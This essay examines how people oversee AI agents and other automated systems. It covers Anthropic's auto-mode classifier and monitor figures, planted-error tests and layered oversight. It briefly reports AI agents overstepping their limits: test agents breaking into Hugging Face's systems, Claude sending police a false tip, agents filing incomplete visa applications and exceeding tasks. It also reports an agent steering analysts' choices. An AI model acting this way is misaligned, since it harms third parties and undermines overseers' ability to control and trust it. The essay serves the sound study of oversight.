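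Since 14 August 2026, Anthropic has started new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans in "auto mode", in which the classifier reviews actions in the user's place. In October the company announced that most of its Claude apps would follow. The user becomes a safety backstop, hearing about an action mainly when the classifier has blocked it and the agent cannot find another way. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user had not asked for, compared with 6.3% of those with manual approval. However, users had chosen their own mode, and an AI model graded the harm, so the gap may not be due to auto mode alone.

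### Thirty thousand agents and fifty cases a week

AI companies are the heaviest users of agents, and their own figures show that a person can see little of the agents' work. In September 2026, Anthropic proposed reporting how well AI companies oversee their agents in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* gives Anthropic's numbers.

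| Anthropic's internal agents, August 2026 | |
|---|---|
| Agents at work at the same time on its most-used platform | About 30,000 |
| Decisions analysed during the month | More than 1 billion |
| Decisions that an automatic monitor blocked beforehand | About 1 in 47,000 |
| Transcripts that a second automatic system flagged afterwards | 1 to 2 in 1,000 |
| High-priority cases that reached human reviewers | About 50 a week |

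Reading a billion decisions at one second each would take 278,000 hours. That is a month's work for about 1,700 people, nearly half of Anthropic's staff of more than 3,500. No company could work this way, so the automatic systems almost entirely determine what people see. Without the monitor's catch rate, the low share of blocked decisions could mean either that the agents rarely do anything harmful or that the monitor rarely detects it.

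AI agents still depend on people. Business Today reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's measured AI research and development work under human oversight, but had not reached full autonomy in any area. An internal Anthropic study from October found that agents spent 80% of their session time waiting for a person to respond, according to Inc. Russia. Even a non-technical employee would need half of her working time to read everything the agents produced in a day. By August, the agents' combined hours were six times those of the employees who ran them. *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026), a Russian report on the same study, notes that these hours measure running time, not useful work.

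The waiting creates pressure to check less. An employee with ten idle agents can restart them by approving their requests quickly, and her employer can save more time by no longer requiring approval. The pace of AI development may add to this pressure. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, concluded in November that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

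In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On 26 August, METR published an independent investigation of how the agents had behaved, reasoned and collaborated.

Agents that collaborate can leave an overseer far more to read than agents that work alone. If 500 agents sent 100 messages each, for example, an overseer who spent ten seconds on every message would need about 139 hours, or three and a half working weeks, to read them all. A stop button is of little use if the harm is done before the overseer reaches the message that reveals it.

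The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент* reports two smaller incidents that Anthropic disclosed by late October. During an internal test, Claude sent the police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Agents at the company also submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the US State Department's website. Agents fill in forms routinely, but these actions were harmful because real people would receive the forms.

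### Limits, selective approval and samples

People can set limits before an agent starts, which takes none of their attention while it works. A limit can be a technical restriction on what the agent can do or an instruction that it should follow, and instructions are fragile. Playtech's *O singură propoziție a schimbat comportamentul Claude Code* describes an experiment that tested coding agents in about 7,500 runs. When the researchers removed one sentence about getting the user's consent, the share of comparison tests in which Claude Code went beyond its task rose from 0% to 17.1%. In another study, researchers gave three agents 2,208 vaguely worded requests. The agents broke at least one limit in 56% to 68% of runs, and warnings about the consequences made no significant difference when the target was unclear.

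Technical restrictions are firmer. The welfare office could let its agent propose which records to merge but give it no permission to delete any. The agent then could not delete records even if it misunderstood its instructions. But people can set up a restriction wrongly, so somebody has to check that it works.

Another proposal is to ask for approval only when an action is irreversible. According to TechRadar, Anthropic argues that requiring approval for every action adds friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company has a commercial interest in this view, but its experiment with the testers supports it. Selective approval also makes dangerous requests a larger share of those a person sees. If one request in 200 is dangerous and the system can safely allow 190 of the harmless ones, the person sees ten requests, including the dangerous one. The experiments on rare targets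 suggest that people would then miss fewer dangerous requests.

It is difficult to decide which actions are irreversible. Relins and Birks point out that the stakes of an output depend on what people later do with it. A summary of an incident seems like a minor convenience, but a supervisor may use it to decide whether to act on a concern about someone's safety. Similarly, the welfare office can restore a merged record from a backup, but it can't restore a home that the applicant has lost in the meantime.

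A sequence of steps may also cause harm even if no single step warrants a request for approval. Mitchell and colleagues suggest letting the agent finish a logical unit of work, then showing all the changes together. The supervisor could then see each match next to the deletion that depends on it, provided that nothing takes effect until she agrees.

Sampling can show how agents behave when nobody has raised an alarm. The auditor should pick whole tasks and follow each from the request to the result, because if she looked only at a randomly chosen deletion, she would not see the faulty match that led to it. She should also include tasks that the automatic systems did not flag. If Anthropic's reviewers saw only the 50 escalated cases a week, they would learn how often the monitors raise false alarms, but nothing about what the monitors miss.

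### When an AI system decides what the person sees

The remaining proposal is to have AI systems watch the agents and report to a person. *Agentic Autonomy Levels* (Osmani, 2026) describes "manager agents" that hand out work to other agents, check the results and pass on to a person only the decisions that a human must make. Osmani thinks people who work this way may already be running hundreds or thousands of agents.

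Anthropic's classifier is a well-documented example of an AI system that checks another. In the March tests, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent attempted a dangerous action that nobody had authorised. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic advised against replacing careful human review with the classifier where the stakes are high, and repeated in August that people should review high-stakes changes themselves.

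The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removed these so that the agent could not persuade the classifier that a bad action was fine. This gives the classifier some of the independence that a human challenger needs, but it runs on one of Anthropic's own models and may share weaknesses with the agent it checks.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a request to "clean up" some work does not authorise an agent to erase the work's history. This suggests that the user is still a better source than any monitor on what she meant, so a short question about her intention may be more useful than asking her to judge a technical command.

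She may not hold on to her own view for long, though. In October, Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) reported an experiment in which 50 professional analysts used Claude Code to assess an invented advice programme for farms. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* describes the method. The analysts made four choices, each between two reasonable options, such as how to measure a farm's productivity. For each choice, the researchers randomly assigned the agent an option to argue for. The agent was not allowed to misrepresent the data, and the analysts did not know about its assigned preferences.

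The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if the agent had no influence. Those who had stated a preference before the agent argued its case switched in 60% of cases when it disagreed with them, but in only 6% when it agreed. When they explained their choices afterwards, 77% reused at least one of the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned where the argument came from. About half of those who answered a final questionnaire thought the recommendation reflected their own judgement more than the agent's.

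These analysts did not necessarily make mistakes, since both options were reasonable and a good argument is a proper reason to change one's mind. The researchers had also deliberately strengthened the agent's preferences. The agent influenced the final recommendation less. Of the analysts whose agent favoured the option that made the programme look better, 54% recommended expanding it, compared with 36% of the others. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* reports that this effect was not statistically significant in the main analysis. The result is still troubling for oversight, because an analyst who has absorbed the agent's arguments will find it hard to notice when they are wrong. Stating a view beforehand, which Mitchell and colleagues recommend, apparently gave only partial protection.

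People with no knowledge of their own are more vulnerable to wrong AI suggestions. TecnoAndroid also describes five experiments by Walter Quattrociocchi and colleagues, in which 3,132 participants answered difficult questions and could always say that they did not know. When an AI system offered deliberately wrong suggestions, participants admitted ignorance far less often, their accuracy fell to about a third of what it was without AI, and their confidence nearly doubled. An overseer who would otherwise have said "I don't know" and asked for help may instead approve a wrong answer.

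An organisation that relies on AI to summarise or flag cases should therefore ask how its overseer could tell if a summary were wrong. She may know what she wanted, have facts from outside the system, or have done the work long enough to notice an odd result. That kind of experience may become scarcer. Between January 2025 and June 2026, the share of beginners among Anthropic's technical hires fell from 27% to 9%. The company was also growing and reorganising, so AI may not be the only cause. But people who never do the work as beginners will find it harder to check later.

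The supervisor in the welfare office could phone the two applicants whose records the agent wants to merge. That would take five minutes and settle the matter, because the applicants know they are different people. If she can only ask a second agent to check the first, and it reads the same two records, she gets another opinion but no new evidence.

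## Which role suits which decision, and how can one test whether it works?

An organisation can choose an overseer's role by looking at five features of the decision. No law or standard prescribes them, but they follow from the cases in which overseers have succeeded or failed.

The right role depends partly on how much time is available and whether anyone can undo a mistake. If harm follows within seconds, a human backstop helps only if they have a clear signal and a control that works at once. With hours or days, a team member can weigh the case or a challenger can dispute it. A challenger can also review the decision afterward if somebody can still reverse it. Otherwise, the check has to come before the decision, or people have to limit in advance what the system may do.

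The choice of role also depends on how visible errors are, because a backstop can react only to errors she can see. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 36 people overseeing a coding agent. They were confident while missing silent defects, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would reveal a fault. Hidden errors call for someone who works through the case again, and she will do this better if she has information the system lacks. Finally, the choice depends on whether errors are isolated or follow a pattern, since patterned errors call for someone who compares many decisions.

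| | Cancer screening scan | Loan refusal | Military target in a fast engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | Hours or days | Days | Seconds or minutes |
| Can anyone undo a mistake? | A false alarm, mostly; a missed cancer, often not | Usually, if the applicant objects in time | No |
| Are errors visible? | A missed cancer may stay hidden for years | Hardly, since nobody sees whether a refused applicant would have repaid | Often only after the attack, if at all |
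| Does the person know more than the system? | Yes, if she has earlier scans and can read the images herself | The applicant does, but the bank's employee does only if she asks | Often not |
| Isolated or patterned errors? | Both | Mostly patterned, because one model scores everybody | Both, and a fault can recur in every engagement |
| Most suitable arrangement | Team member | Challenger | Limits before launch, plus a backstop who watches for malfunctions |

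The radiologist should be a team member because she has time to read the scan and can see things the AI missed. If she were only a backstop, nothing would alert her to a cancer the AI had overlooked.

An employee who signs loan refusals after seeing only a score adds little. The bank would do better to let a tested model decide the clear cases and pay a challenger to reconsider refusals with evidence from the applicants. It also needs an analyst to look for patterns, but refused applicants never get the chance to repay, so she can't tell which refusals were mistakes. To find out, the bank could lend to a random sample of people just below the cut-off. If it lent €5,000 each to 200 of them and 15% repaid nothing, it would lose €150,000 but learn how often the model is wrong about such people.

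### Does oversight weaken as the stakes rise?

Michael Santoro, a professor of management, argues in a 2026 essay for West Point's Modern War Institute that in combat, a last-minute human override is the least reliable way to correct an algorithm's mistakes. He disagrees with the many people who think a human matters most when lives are at stake.

Santoro imagines that intelligence has linked a threat to a white van. When a white van appears, soldiers have to judge from its movements, timing and surroundings whether it is dangerous. He argues that if those cues are systematic enough to guide a soldier, engineers can in principle build them into a model. Otherwise, the soldier is relying on intuition under stress, which is a poor basis for a decision to kill. Some people object that every battle is too different for a model to learn from. He replies that a person with seconds to decide will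 probably also fail in a situation too unusual for the model.

Any rule for attacking vans also trades missed threats against civilian deaths. Santoro wants military leaders to settle that trade-off beforehand, through doctrine and rules of engagement, so that it does not vary with the operator. Operators would then watch for signs that the whole system is failing, such as attacks drifting from the pattern the system's designers expected.

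The evidence on backstops supports much of this. But Santoro's argument depends on speed and on what the operator knows, not on the stakes. A planned strike on a building may kill more people than an attack on a van, but still leave an analyst a day to check whether the building is now a school. In that case, the high stakes are a good reason to add a challenger. Santoro's conclusion is narrower than his opening claim, because he rejects relying on an operator who is under extreme time pressure and has no more information than the system. That doesn't rule out relying on a soldier who has just watched a family get into the van and so knows something the system doesn't.

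His reply about unusual situations is also incomplete. A soldier who does not understand what she sees may be able to hold fire, whereas a model may label an unfamiliar van with high confidence. Designers can program a system to hold fire in unfamiliar situations, but the system must then be able to recognise them.

Watching for patterns also has a drawback, because the operator can limit the damage from a fault but not prevent the first deaths. If a fault makes one attack in five wrong and she recognises the problem at the third wrong attack, the system will have made 15 attacks on average by then. Most of the protection therefore has to come from tests and limits before launch. Santoro presents no data on how well people would do this monitoring.

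### Combining roles in layers

An organisation rarely has to choose a single role. Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into at least three layers: real-time, systemic and compliance oversight. One of their examples is software that transcribes recorded job interviews and scores each applicant's suitability from 0 to 100%. Poor sound causes transcription errors, especially for applicants whose first language is not English, which can lower their scores.

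| Layer | Overseer | What she watches | What she can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Hiring manager | Sound quality and transcription errors for one applicant | Ignore the score and assess the applicant herself |
| Systemic | Technician | Scores and fairness measures for groups of applicants over time | Warn the others or stop the software |
| Compliance | Compliance officer | Whether the problems that others report amount to unfair treatment | Stop the software and suggest how to fix it |

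The layers cover each other's gaps only if information passes between them. If a manager corrects ten unfair scores but tells nobody, those applicants benefit, but the technician will not learn why the scores were wrong. The layers can also miss the same problem. If the company does not record applicants' first languages, the technician cannot compare their scores by language, and the compliance officer may never receive a report.

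People in different layers of oversight can have the same role. In a bank, the employee who reconsiders a refused application and the analyst who looks for flaws in the scoring model are both challengers.

Gaube and colleagues also offer a template for documenting these arrangements. The organisation first describes the task, the AI system, the people who use it and the rules they work under. For each relevant layer, it then sets out the overseer's goals, tools, skills, authority and reporting lines. Finally, it describes how the overseer monitors the system, assesses risk, decides and intervenes.

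They tried the template on hiring, air traffic control, medical diagnosis and automated insulin delivery. With insulin delivery, the patient usually oversees the system in real time. She can compare the pump's recommendation with how she feels, prick her finger to check her blood sugar, and switch the automation off. Clinicians review the accumulated data about every three months, which can reveal a recurring problem after meals that she has come to regard as normal.

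Completing the template can expose a gap, such as a layer in which nobody has the authority to stop the system. But a completed template shows only how oversight should work. Gaube and colleagues examined whether people could use the template and whether they found it helpful, but not whether it led overseers to catch more errors.

### Why an override rate proves nothing by itself

Organisations can easily count how often an overseer overrides a system, but they should not use that count to measure her work. To see why, suppose two overseers each review 10,000 decisions and override 100 of them.

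| | Excellent system, attentive overseer | Poor system, inattentive overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Errors by the system | 100 | 1,000 |
| Errors she corrects | 80 | 50 |
| Right decisions she wrongly changes | 20 | 50 |
| Override rate | 1% | 1% |
| Errors that remain | 40 | 1,000 |

The inattentive overseer leaves 25 times as many errors, and her review achieves nothing. A high override rate is just as ambiguous, because it can result from either a bad system or an overseer who distrusts a good one.

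To tell these cases apart, somebody has to establish the right answer for a sample of decisions, including those in which she agreed with the system. The organisation needs those answers to calculate her catch rate and false override rate. Better records of her work can't replace them because, as the Mondaq article points out, an approval record may not show what information the reviewer had or whether she evaluated the case independently.

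A change in the override rate is still worth investigating. If the rate fell from 5% to 1% in a month without any change to the system, the overseer may have stopped checking the decisions, whereas a fall just after an update may mean that the system has improved.

### Planting errors

A more direct test is to plant wrong outputs among the overseer's ordinary cases and count how many she catches. The tester knows the right answers in advance, so doesn't have to reconstruct them later.

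Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) used this method in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* and found that radiologists miss more cancers in normal screening than in a set where cancer is common. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the work of 14 radiologists at a large hospital, using invented patient names and dates of birth. A radiologist learned that a case was a test only if she tried to file a final abnormal report, and none reported recognising one beforehand.

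The planted cases raised the share of mammograms with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%, so cancer remained rare. In ordinary screening, one radiologist read each case, and the group missed 15 cancers. When six of the radiologists later read the same images in a laboratory, all six found the same seven of those 15, so specialists were able to see these seven. Evans and colleagues suggest that hospitals could use the method routinely to check quality. To test oversight of an AI tool, a hospital would also have to attach a wrong AI result to each planted scan.

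The number of planted errors determines how much the test can reveal. If an overseer catches a share p of n planted errors, the usual 95% margin is

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

An overseer who catches 40 of 50 planted errors has a measured catch rate of 80%, but her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 69% to 91%, a margin of about 11 percentage points either way. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases, so it falls to 5.5 points with 200 planted errors and to 2.8 with 800.

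If the hypothetical welfare office planted one error in every 200 files, a caseworker who reads 60 files a day would need about eight months to see 50 planted errors. Ten caseworkers would together need less than four weeks, but each would see only about five. The office would then know how well the group performs but almost nothing about any individual caseworker. Planting errors more often would speed up the test but make it less realistic, because errors would be less rare.

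The office also has to test her on right outputs. Suppose she wrongly changes two of 50, or 4%. The true rate at which she overrides right outputs could then be anywhere from about 1% to 13%. If the system gets 5% of decisions wrong and she catches 80% of those errors, she reduces the total number of errors only if that rate is below 4.2%. In this case, 50 outputs would therefore be too few to show whether she does more good than harm. The office would need several hundred, which it can take from her ordinary work if somebody independently confirms that they were right.

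Planted errors also have to resemble real ones, and people can plant only the kinds of error they have thought of. Random audits of ordinary decisions are still the way to find other kinds.

### What airports have learned

Airport security has used planted errors on a large scale. At many airports, software adds stored images of guns, knives and bombs to X-ray images of real luggage. This gives screeners more practice with rare threats and feedback on their performance. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports must retrain and pass a test before returning to work if they detect too few of the added images.

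Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, studied one European airport where screeners detected 88% of the projected threats. They asked 51 professional screeners to rate 600 of the images and estimated that 34% of the airport's projected images looked unrealistic. Some threats seemed to pass through another object, and others lay where no terrorist would hide them, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for threats projected onto loose items in a tray, but only 8% for those projected onto a bag.

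Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the detection rate probably overstates how well screeners detect real threats. Screeners might learn to look for flaws in the picture instead of weapons. The rate is still useful for comparing screeners, because those who do better on projected threats also do better on a separate certification test.

A test programme also needs reliable records. In 2016 the GAO, which audits government agencies for the US Congress, found that some American airports had not sent their results to the national database as required, partly because of incompatible software. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs airport screening, could therefore make only limited use of the results to improve training. The GAO also reported that the TSA had found the pass rates from one of its undercover testing programmes unreliable.

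Undercover tests can produce much worse results. According to an earlier ABC News report cited by Good Morning America, screening failed to stop undercover inspectors with weapons or explosive materials 95% of the time. This figure is not comparable with the European airport's 88%, because the inspectors tested the whole checkpoint, not just the reading of X-ray images. But it is a reason not to treat a screener's score on projected images as the chance of stopping an attacker.

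### When overseers expect the test

People who know they are being tested may work more carefully than usual. If a welfare office announces a test week, its caseworkers may read every file closely that week, and the result will be a poor guide to how they work the following month. They may also override correct outputs because they expect to find errors, which is another reason to measure both rates.

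Expecting a test distorts the result less if the testing never stops. Airport screeners know that a projected threat could appear at any time, which may keep them alert for real ones. Their measured catch rate reflects their work under permanent testing, and it may fall if the employer ends the programme.

An employer can tell overseers about the programme without revealing which cases are tests. The 14 radiologists all agreed in writing to take part in a study. This openness matters for trust, as does how the employer uses the results. Overseers who expect punishment for every miss have a reason to warn each other about planted cases. The employer must also ensure that no planted case leads to a real payment, treatment or arrest.

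### Checklists and measured outcomes

An authority could check whether a company complies with the AI Act by inspecting its oversight arrangements or by measuring what its overseers achieve. Langer, Lazar and Baum examine both approaches in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* and find serious difficulties with each.

A checklist might cover whether the overseer has received training, knows about automation bias and has a stop button. An auditor can work through it quickly, but a company could tick every box and still have an overseer who misses most errors. The list could also grow without end to cover her skills, the length of her shifts and more. It is also unclear how often to repeat the check.

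Measuring outcomes means having overseers monitor a system for a set period and recording whether they detect errors and override them correctly. This gives direct evidence of effectiveness, but it takes money and experts in psychology or human-computer interaction. The results may not apply to another workplace, or to the same one after the system or staff change.

Some requirements are hard to test by either method because nobody agrees on the right answer. A system cannot satisfy every definition of fairness at once, so an overseer may correct a score under one definition and introduce an error under another. It is also hard to establish whether a person "understands" a system's limits. The appropriate test also depends on the work, because supervising a self-driving car requires staying alert for long periods, while reviewing job applications may require training in ethical reasoning.

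Langer, Lazar and Baum warn that without concrete standards, small companies will not know whether they comply, and almost any arrangement could pass because a company could always argue afterwards that its oversight was the best possible. They suggest combining the methods, for example by adding an empirical test when a checklist gives no clear result.

This makes sense because the two methods, inspection and planted errors, detect different failures. Planted errors may never reveal a broken stop button, since nobody needs it during the test, but an inspector can find the fault by pressing it. Inspecting training certificates won't reveal that an overseer catches only 12 of 50 planted errors. The company should set its minimum catch rate and maximum false override rate before the test to prevent excuses afterwards.

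Existing research offers limited help in choosing those numbers. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most work on oversight is either conceptual or based on artificial tasks and indirect measures, and researchers are only beginning to study how people oversee AI in real settings.

### When no human role is enough

Gaube and colleagues leave open what should happen when meaningful oversight is not possible. That depends first on whether the system needs an overseer. If tests show that it is safe enough on its own within fixed limits, as a car's automatic emergency brake may be, the lack of an effective overseer is no reason to ban it.

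Suppose, however, that a weapon system misidentifies five targets in 100, and the military has decided to accept no more than one. An operator would have to catch four of the five errors. In realistic tests, with the ten seconds she would have in combat, she catches 30%, which leaves 3.5 errors in 100. The military could give her more time, provide a separate source of information, improve the system or restrict it to situations where it makes fewer mistakes. It would then have to test the new arrangement. If nobody can devise a realistic test, the military has no evidence that she would catch any errors and should not rely on her.

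The limit should also depend on what would happen without the system. If soldiers working without it misidentify ten targets in 100, rejecting the system could lead to more innocent deaths than using it. But if they misidentify only two, using the system with its operator does more harm.

An organisation should not use an AI system that is too dangerous to run uncorrected unless a feasible combination of people and limits has been shown to reduce the harm to a level the organisation can justify. Without that evidence, it should conclude that no human role is enough.
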